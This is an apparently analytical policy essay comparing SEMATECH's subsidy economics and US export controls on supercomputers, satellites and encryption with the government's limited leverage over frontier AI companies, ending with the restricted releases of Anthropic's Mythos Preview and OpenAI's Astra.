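Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floor did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry because it ignored the learning curve. A company may sensibly sell its first chips at a loss to gain the experience that lowers its later costs, but under the floor this counted as unfair. Although the policy was meant to reduce dependence on Japanese chipmakers, it guaranteed unusually high profits to makers of memory chips, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. The floor didn't apply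 inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their American competitors.

### How SEMATECH worked

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology," was incorporated in August 1987 and set up in Austin, Texas. It had 14 members by 1988, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, Motorola and National Semiconductor. Its rules barred it from selling chips, and it did not design them. Members shared manufacturing research but still competed over which chips to make.

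Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favored big companies. A firm with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent, while a firm with $3 billion would have paid only half a percent. The Defense Department matched the members' money with up to $100 million a year through DARPA.

Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for periods of 6 to 30 months, according to Irwin and Klenow (1996) in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. These employees took what they learned back to their companies. Executives said this personal contact was the easiest way to spread SEMATECH's technology, but small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

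Only US-owned chipmakers could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with American operations, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi and Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, identify as NEC. Members could still form joint ventures with foreign companies, so the rule was better at excluding foreign companies from the consortium than at keeping knowledge in the country.

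SEMATECH at first planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes on its own production line. The National Academies explain that its managers came to doubt this plan because the members' factories differed so much in quality that many could not have used a highly sophisticated process. The largest members were also more worried about losing their American equipment suppliers. According to the Defense Science Board, American companies had held more than 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment in the early 1970s and less than half by 1986. Many were too small to survive a long contest with Japanese conglomerates.

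SEMATECH therefore began paying equipment makers to improve their products. It spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on such projects in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. At first, an equipment maker that accepted its help could not sell the resulting product to nonmembers for a year. Nonmembers and equipment makers hated this rule, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a six- to nine-month lead.

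Some members left SEMATECH over the new policy. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned work on advanced manufacturing processes to give money to equipment companies.

DARPA paid half of SEMATECH's costs but had little control over the research. In the spring of 1988 it told SEMATECH's board to appoint a chief executive or lose its funding, and Noyce took the job. Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, finds that the government received no tangible technology for its money, because SEMATECH's structure and funding let the companies choose the research. DARPA had wanted work on chips designed for a single use, which weapons often need in small numbers, and on more advanced ways to print circuits. Benzmiller still credits the agency with helping SEMATECH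 reach its commercial goals. That may have been enough if the purpose was to keep an American industry alive, but the Defense Science Board had expected the military to get chips as well.

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, and the remaining members then paid more than before. SEMATECH had begun working with foreign companies in 1995, and in 1999 it reorganized as International SEMATECH, which later had eight American and five foreign members.

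### Commitment or sharing?

Whether the public money led to more research depends partly on why companies joined SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow describe two possible reasons for joining such a consortium. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promise to spend more on research that also benefits their rivals, which each would otherwise be tempted to leave to others. A subsidy can be justified in this case because it helps pay for research that would not otherwise happen. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members save money by doing together the research each would have done alone. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have every reason to do this without a subsidy.

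They express the sharing hypothesis as a formula:

E = R + (1 + λ) × θ × S

E is a member's effective research, meaning the amount it would have had to spend on its own research to learn as much as it did. R is what it spends on its own research, and S is all members' total dues. λ is the government's matching rate, which equals 1 if the government adds a dollar for every dollar of dues. θ is the usefulness value, meaning how much a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth to a member compared with a dollar of its own.

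Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales. Their dues add up to 14 percent of one company's sales, and the government's equal match brings this to 28 percent. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH's work is worth 2.8 percent of sales to each member. A member that wants the same effective research as before can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales. It still pays 1 percent in dues, so its total research spending falls by 1.8 percent of sales. For any value of θ, own research falls by 28θ percent of sales and total research by 28θ − 1 percent.

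A company that used to spend 10 percent of its sales on research would now spend 8.2 percent, with 7.2 percent going to its own research and 1 percent to dues. It would still get the equivalent of 10 percent in effective research, because SEMATECH would contribute the other 2.8 percent. Without the government's match, the company would save 0.4 percent of sales instead of 1.8 percent, so in this example most of the members' saving comes from the taxpayer.

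Irwin and Klenow tested the two hypotheses using 689 annual observations of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. They compared members' and nonmembers' research spending as a share of sales, adjusting for each company's age and usual spending and for conditions in each year. Members' average spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterward, but nonmembers' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After the adjustments, membership appeared to reduce research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales.

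Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percent of sales as the typical reduction in research spending and estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH. This favors the sharing hypothesis, since the commitment hypothesis predicts a rise. But their sample included only 6 of the 14 members, because it was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors. The $300 million is based on those six companies' 1991 sales, so it leaves out IBM, AT&T, Motorola and others, which may have responded differently. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members directly. Of the five that answered, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

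### Replies to the estimate

Under the sharing hypothesis, members spent less on research because they could learn as much for less money, so a fall in spending doesn't mean that SEMATECH failed. Intel contributed about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Most executives the GAO surveyed in 1991 were generally satisfied with SEMATECH, and some said they had begun to buy more American equipment. The GAO concluded in 1992 that such a consortium could improve an industry's technology while protecting the government's interests. However, the members' satisfaction is weak evidence that a subsidy was justified, since they paid only half the cost of the research.

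Flamm and Wang, writing for the National Research Council, raise more serious doubts about the estimate itself. They obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had switched the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One published fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. The corresponding estimate that gave large companies more weight still showed a fall of 1.53 points, so the result depended heavily on the weighting. Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors.

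They added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

Flamm and Wang also dispute what such a fall would prove. Irwin and Klenow's formula assumes that SEMATECH's research replaces research that members would have done themselves, but sharing can increase total research. Suppose two companies each need to complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own, and neither product would earn enough to cover the full cost. If they split the preliminary work, both products may become worth developing. A subsidy can also make sense even if rivals copy nothing, because an inventor usually can't collect the full value of an invention from its users.

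Flamm and Wang are certain only that many members found SEMATECH worth its cost, because they kept paying after the subsidy ended. The continued payments are good evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members by 1996, but they don't show whether rival companies would have started it in 1987 without federal money.

### Other reasons for the American recovery

American chipmakers regained ground against their Japanese rivals after the mid-1980s, and some people gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow list other changes at about the same time: the dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad; the trade agreement limited Japanese competition; and microprocessors, in which American companies were stronger, became more important relative to memory chips.

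The timing also makes it unlikely that SEMATECH started the industry's recovery, though it may have helped to sustain it. Profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work. Its research would have taken at least a year or so to affect production, and its large program for equipment makers came later still.

The growth of microprocessors also weakens the Defense Science Board's argument. The board thought that leadership in most chips would follow leadership in DRAMs. American companies instead recovered partly by doing well in products where design mattered more. The board had noticed this American strength in 1987 but expected it to fade.

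### A joint body for AI research

SEMATECH worked best in areas where its members shared suppliers and did not compete. AI companies also share suppliers of chips, networking equipment and data-center hardware, and they could jointly test and set standards for this equipment. They could also share research on protecting model weights from theft or on testing models for dangerous abilities. The commitment argument for a subsidy is fairly strong for this research, because a better security method or test would help every company, including those that had not paid for it.

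Research on how to train better models would be much harder to share. SEMATECH's members could pool manufacturing research because they could still compete on their chip designs. An AI company's training methods are a large part of what distinguishes its product. Engineers on loan to a joint laboratory would know those methods, so members would probably send less valuable people or tell them to say little.

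Frontier AI also has fewer companies to share research. If four equal AI companies each paid 1 percent of sales, with the same government match and the same θ of 0.1, each would get research worth 0.8 percent of its sales under SEMATECH's formula, which is less than its dues. To save money, they would need a θ above 0.125, meaning the research would have to be more useful to each member than in the example with 14 companies.

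Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* warns that companies that agree on one technical direction may miss better ones, especially early in a technology's development. It also notes that most industry consortia, including SEMATECH, focused on work expected to produce results within three to five years, and that members needed their own researchers to use those results. A joint AI body would therefore be a poor substitute for publicly funded long-term research or companies' own research.

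Limiting membership to US-owned companies would be simple for the leading American AI developers but not for their suppliers, since much of the manufacturing of advanced AI chips is done in Taiwan. The government would also have less financial influence than DARPA had over SEMATECH. A grant of $100 million a year paid for half of SEMATECH, but the same amount would be small to companies that spend billions on computing. If the government wanted particular security research from them, it would need to write that research into the agreement before paying.

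## Export controls on supercomputers, satellites and encryption

The Defense Department paid for SEMATECH to keep American firms ahead of foreign ones. Export controls instead protect a lead by slowing other countries down, and exporters bear much of the cost. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the US government used them on supercomputers, satellites and encryption software. They worked best on products that few companies made and buyers could not easily replace.

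To control an export, officials first define the item and put it on a list. They then set a threshold, such as a computing speed, below which companies can export it without a license. Above the threshold, the exporter must apply for a license, and the decision depends largely on the destination. Someone must also check the end user, because a university that buys a computer may pass it on to a weapons laboratory.

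The State Department's Munitions List is separate from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods and covers weapons under the much stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Companies that sold satellites and encryption software spent years trying to get their products off the Munitions List.

### CoCom and the Toshiba machine tools

The United States could not keep advanced goods from the Soviet Union by itself, because European and Japanese firms made many of the same things. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By the mid-1980s the members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors, so each government enforced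 the lists under its own laws.

In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computerized controllers. The machines could shape the complicated curves of a quiet submarine propeller. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment.

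Neither government noticed the sale. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom in late 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and acted only in 1987, under American pressure. Toshiba's chairman and president then resigned, and Japan stiffened its penalties. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

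American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. The sale's effect is uncertain, because the Soviet navy had started to quiet its submarines before the machines arrived. It had also learned from an American spy, John Walker, how easily the US Navy could track its submarines. It is much clearer that enforcement failed. Two allies had agreed to withhold these machines, which were far too big to smuggle, but false paperwork got them through.

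CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a voluntary forum that had 33 member countries in 2002. *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2002) says that the arrangement was generally considered ineffective.

### A speed limit for computers

For computers, officials set the threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated this figure from a machine's design, so it measured the machine's theoretical speed rather than its speed on a particular program. In 1993 the government treated a computer of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, but five years later the average office computer was faster.

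GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the computer export rules that the Clinton administration introduced in January 1996, which sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Buyers in tier 2 needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. Most of the controversy was about tier 3, some 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get faster computers without a license than military buyers could, and the exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had.

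The limits for tier 3 rose quickly, as later GAO reports and Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testimony by a GAO official, record.

| Date announced or in force | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
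| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit grew about 27-fold in the six years, or 72 months, from January 1996 to January 2002. Its doubling time was:

72 ÷ log₂(190,000 ÷ 7,000) = 72 ÷ 4.76 ≈ 15 months

The 15-month figure is based on limits for the same kind of buyer in the same group of countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years, or a doubling about every ten months, but it starts from the 195 MTOPS limit, which predates the tiers. If the limit had doubled every 18 months, a common estimate for chip performance, it would have reached only 112,000 MTOPS by 2002. Officials were therefore loosening the rule somewhat faster than chips were improving.

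A rising limit can at best delay a buyer. If the limit doubles every 15 months, a machine eight times as fast as the initial limit would need no license after just under four years.

Between fiscal 1995 and 1997, applications for computer export licenses fell from 459 to 125, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. Exporters continued to sell computers without individual licenses. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 high-performance computers this way and India bought 19. After 17 machines illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object.

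### Were the machines uncontrollable?

The Clinton administration based the 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. Such machines were small, sold in large numbers through dealers, and easy to upgrade. About two years after a model went on sale, its first buyers would start replacing it, and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines. Enforcing controls on these computers would cost more than the government and industry were willing to pay.

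GAO found no data in the study to support these conclusions. The researchers had not calculated the cost of enforcement, and their estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. They were also instructed to assess how countries such as China could use the computers militarily, but they left this out because the government had not collected the information. The administration raised the limits without that assessment. An Energy Department study of the nuclear risks, finished in June 1998, concluded that faster computers would help China's weapons program the most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests.

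GAO also found little foreign competition. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and they had to follow American rules. There were few Japanese and European manufacturers, and GAO could confirm sales to tier 3 countries by only one of them, a German company.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the policy at a hearing published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1999). He said that the market had developed as the Stanford researchers predicted, and that the number of foreign manufacturers did not matter because a Chinese weapons program might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten. His staff had found used machines above 2,000 MTOPS for sale on websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. He also said that engineers had designed the weapons then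 in the American arsenal on computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS.

Newer weapons took more computing, which weakens Reinsch's last point. According to Johnson, designers of the Joint Strike Fighter used machines rated at 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and one submarine design task ran on a 21,000-MTOPS machine. But Reinsch was right that a few secondhand computers could be enough for a weapons laboratory.

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls did not work, because engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. They had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A better measure of speed would not have solved this, because the government did not control the parts. The conclusion is compatible with GAO's 1998 finding, because in 1998 GAO had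 looked for foreign companies that sold finished supercomputers, and in 2000 it considered whether buyers could build their own. The Stanford researchers were broadly right when they warned about clusters in 1995, though they had not proved it.

Clusters were imperfect substitutes for purpose-built supercomputers. Scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine. So when President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS a few months later, he let countries buy computers they had struggled to build.

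The administration had told Congress that ten companies would soon sell machines of about that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not studied foreign availability themselves because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. The Defense Department had relied on AT&T in much the same way in 1981. The United States also raised its limit without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, who kept theirs at 28,000.

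Inspections could not make up for a loose export limit. American officials still had more than 700 checks to do in China, where the government decided when they could visit. Inspectors could usually confirm only where a computer was, not what its owner was doing with it.

### Satellites on the Munitions List

Controls on satellites should have been easier to maintain than controls on supercomputers, because only a handful of companies could build a large communications satellite and, unlike a supercomputer, it could not be assembled from office computers.

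The State Department had treated commercial satellites as munitions since 1976. President George H. W. Bush moved the less advanced ones to the Commerce Department in 1992, and President Clinton moved the rest in 1996. But in 1995 and 1996 two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American satellites, and engineers from Hughes and Loral allegedly helped China find the causes without the U.S. government's permission. Members of Congress feared that this advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that returned satellites to the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them.

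The new rules applied to parts as well as whole satellites. CSIS cites a $100 million European satellite with a $15 American component, which would now need a State Department license for export. Under Commerce rules, American content had to reach 25 percent of the satellite's value before US export controls applied. The Munitions List also covered a heat sensor that railroads had used since the 1950s to find overheated bearings. A typical satellite sale needed nine approvals, which took four months on average.

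### How much business did American satellite makers lose?

The sources agree that the American share of the market fell after 1999, but their estimates count different things. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent. A study by the Satellite Industry Association and the consulting firm Futron, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, reports a fall from 75 to 45 percent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives three measures of its own.

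| What the share counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial communications satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) | The Space Review |
| Commercial satellites, by the industry's count | 75% (1990s average) | 45% (2000) | Los Angeles Times |
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
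| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, were the industry's main commercial product. The 45 percent figure seems to be based on a single year's orders for them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) reports 13 American orders and 16 European ones in 2000, which gives an American share of 45 percent. In 1998 there were 16 American orders and 6 European ones. With so few orders, three or four contracts could change the share by ten points or more. Satellite Today (2000) put the American share of contracts at 38 percent for the first seven months of 2000.

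The 84 percent figure includes dozens of small satellites that American companies built in the late 1990s for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. The 83 percent figure probably does too. The decline in the American share of geostationary satellites, from 72 to 62 percent, leaves out that temporary boom, so it is likely the fairest measure of what American manufacturers lost.

Revenue figures lag behind orders because the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two or three years after it is ordered. Revenue from 1999 to 2001 therefore came largely from satellites ordered before the new rules. Yet the American share had already dropped to 52 percent in those years, and that drop made up about half of the total decline.

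### Other causes and "ITAR-free" satellites

The State Department blamed competition and technical faults in American satellites. European governments were also backing their own manufacturers. Some people pointed to the strong dollar, but CSIS notes that total American exports kept growing for most of 2000, and that orders for large American aircraft recovered while satellite orders did not.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, emphasizes the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar. The collapse probably reduced the American market share by hurting American firms more than their competitors, since they had built most of the satellites for those networks. But it doesn't explain well why European manufacturers won ten more orders in 2000 than in 1998.

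Some customers said they left because of the rules. A Singapore company canceled a $450 million order with Hughes after the State Department objected to a launch on a Chinese rocket. The Canadian Space Agency gave up on a $75 million American contract and hired an Italian firm. Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Hoffner calculates that the reported losses equaled about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but around 1 percent of its total revenue. The companies had a reason to blame the rules for lost sales, because they wanted them loosened.

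The French manufacturer Alcatel began advertising satellites without American parts in 2002, and American officials cited these "ITAR-free" products as proof that the controls had backfired. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, but its first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005. The State Department later discovered that the best-selling model had always contained American parts for which suppliers had neglected to get licenses. By 2013 the manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the whole line. The American share of satellite revenue reached 69 percent that year, although satellites were still on the Munitions List.

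The rules evidently cost American companies some sales, but they did not ruin the industry. Parts suppliers may have suffered more. CSIS reports that their market share fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 2000, though some of that decline may have come before the rules changed.

Any security benefit is harder to find. Chinese operators bought satellites from Europe and Israel instead, and China sold its own design to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that only the United States, among spacefaring countries, controlled all commercial satellites as munitions, and that this did not protect the United States because buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. The departments still wanted exports to require Commerce Department licenses, since even an ordinary satellite could give an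 inexperienced country basic military communications. Congress allowed the move to Commerce licensing, which took effect in 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, so the State Department put it on the Munitions List. When ordinary software began to include encryption, the list covered that software too.

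The threshold for encryption was key length. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, but stronger products were much harder to export. Some companies sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using idle computers. In 1997 volunteers broke a 56-bit key by linking thousands of machines over the internet, a method much like the clustering that defeated the MTOPS limits.

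Software was also hard to keep in the country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The State Department ruled in 1994 that anyone could export a textbook containing encryption code but that a disk with the same code needed a license.

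Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not strike down the rules. The government had already relaxed them, so no final ruling settled how far it could restrict the publication of code.

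President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most buyers after a single technical review. Programmers could put freely available source code online if they notified the government. Both the court cases and business put pressure on officials. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

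The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in popular software, which may have helped American intelligence agencies for some years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys that the controls had required in exported software, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

### When controls held

Controls worked best when there were few suppliers. Reinsch told the Senate that Cold War controls had helped keep large computers from the Soviets because those machines needed extensive support from the manufacturer. The same controls failed for cheaper computers that sold in the thousands and needed little support.

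Having few suppliers does not make export controls effective if the suppliers' governments disagree. Five companies dominated the market for large communications satellites, but two were European, and European governments saw commercial satellites as ordinary dual-use goods. The allies agreed about the danger of missiles, as they never did about television satellites, and their controls on missile technology have worked better. According to CSIS, almost all members of the international agreement on missile exports scrupulously kept sensitive parts away from missile programs.

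Export controls mainly provide time, so substitutes also have to be slow to arrive. Supercomputer controls lost that benefit when buyers could use clusters of ordinary computers instead. And officials must be able to check where the goods are. An inspector can find a milling machine or a supercomputer if the host country allows a visit, but nobody can count the copies of a program. Toshiba's milling machines were easy to check and had few suppliers, and the allies had agreed to withhold them, but the control failed because Japan did not check where they went.

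Encryption software met none of these conditions by the late 1990s. The controls on it are the nearest precedent for controlling AI model weights, which are also easy to copy. The legal argument for publishing weights may be weaker than the one for publishing encryption source code, since people can read source code to learn how a program works but can't read billions of numbers in the same way.

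Encryption software also ran on any personal computer, while the weights of the largest AI models are useful only with expensive chips, which the government also controls. An AI company that runs its model only on its own machines may have just a few copies to guard. Controls on weights could therefore work for a while if only a few companies have comparable models and those companies protect them from theft. The controls would lose most of their value once somebody published an equivalent model.

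## Who pays for frontier AI and who learns first what it can do

To control exports of a product, officials have to know what it can do. With frontier AI, they depend largely on the companies that build it to tell them. They also have little financial leverage over those companies, because the federal government is a small customer.

### Contract ceilings and company revenue

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototype AI tools for national security. The department may pay up to $200 million under each agreement, but it can pay much less. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the maximum.

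Anthropic's finances are the easiest of the four to compare with its contract, because it published detailed accounts before selling stock. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

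Anthropic's agreement was for two years, with a ceiling of $200 million. If the department paid the full amount in equal installments, it would pay $75 million in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.2 percent of Anthropic's $33.1 billion in revenue for those months. Paying all $200 million in that period would raise the share to only 0.6 percent. The actual payments were probably smaller, because President Trump told all agencies in February to stop using the company's products.

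These percentages cover one agreement, and there is no published total for Anthropic's federal sales. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where an agency's purchases may be hard to identify. But even if federal agencies had spent ten times the ceiling in those nine months, they would have accounted for only 6 percent of its revenue. In 1968, when the chip industry was already selling mostly to civilians, the government bought 37 percent of integrated circuits.

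The other three companies look similar. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, so $200 million would have been about 1.5 percent of its revenue. The share would be much smaller for Google's parent company, which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. xAI is a partial exception because its owner, SpaceX, launches satellites and astronauts for the government, and so depends on Washington much more than xAI's AI sales would suggest.

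Commercial growth shrank the federal share much faster than it had with chips. At Anthropic's sales rate in the first half of 2025, $100 million a year would have been about 4 percent of its revenue, and a year later 0.3 percent.

Sales also understate how much the government uses these products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Similarly, AT&T ran Sandia without a fee. In both cases the payment is a poor measure of what the company or the government gained.

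The government is an even smaller source of investment. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. The four Defense Department ceilings total $800 million, or 1 percent of what Google wanted to raise. In the 1950s, by contrast, the federal government provided about three-quarters of the money for the whole computer field.

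### What a small customer can still do

In 1962, a large government order could pay for a chipmaker to learn how to manufacture its chips. An AI company with billions in cash does not need the Defense Department to pay for its development. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, averaging roughly $1.7 billion each. A $200 million agreement can pay engineers to adapt a model to military networks, but the company has much larger customers to consider when it decides what to build next.

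The government can affect those other customers, though. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how its lawsuit over the label ends. Customers might delay purchases or decide not to buy. Losing 1 percent of its sales would have cost Anthropic about $330 million over nine months, more than the maximum value of its defense contract. Revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, so there is little sign so far that customers are leaving in large numbers.

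AI companies also need things that money alone can't quickly buy. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists government help with chips, power and permits among them. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for private AI data centers, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. A company with $800 billion of computing commitments has good reason to stay on good terms with officials who can offer land or delay a power line.

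Officials can stop a data center by refusing a permit, but they can use permits to change how a model behaves only if they attach conditions to their approval. Local governments and state utility regulators make many of these decisions, and they may care more about electricity bills than about national security.

### Public money for AI research

The government looks more important if we count older research. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularized backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights to reduce its errors. The Air Force funded early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. AI companies now train their models with both methods. These spillovers are enormous, but they give the government no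 leverage over the companies, which can use published research without permission.

Current public programs are small. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes one, the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power, data and training to researchers and teachers. Its two-year pilot supported more than 600 projects, including a study of security problems in AI coding assistants at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. The paper cites an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to this program.

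That ratio compares a single program with an entire industry, so it exaggerates the gap. A federal commission had recommended $32 billion for nondefense AI research by fiscal 2026, and the government provided about a tenth of that, roughly $3 billion. That is a serious research budget, but only 4 percent of what Google planned to raise. Industry also subsidizes some public research, since the National AI Research Resource relies on donations from private companies.

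Public money could matter most in research that companies neglect. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that AI companies devote their computing power to profitable uses and probably use little of it to study how models work and when they might deceive people. A modest grant could make a difference to that research. It could also help train people who can judge what the companies tell the government.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

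In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company showed at launch that the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the US government defend against such models. Restricting access this way gives defenders a chance to repair their software before attackers get a model with similar abilities.

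Anthropic trained Mythos as a general-purpose model, tested it, and decided who could use it. Nobody in the government had ordered a hacking tool, but officials then had to respond to the model. By early June, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to the Cairo Review, the model was also the main reason that AI governance was on the agenda when Chinese and American leaders met in mid-May.

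OpenAI later made a similar decision. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that at first only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

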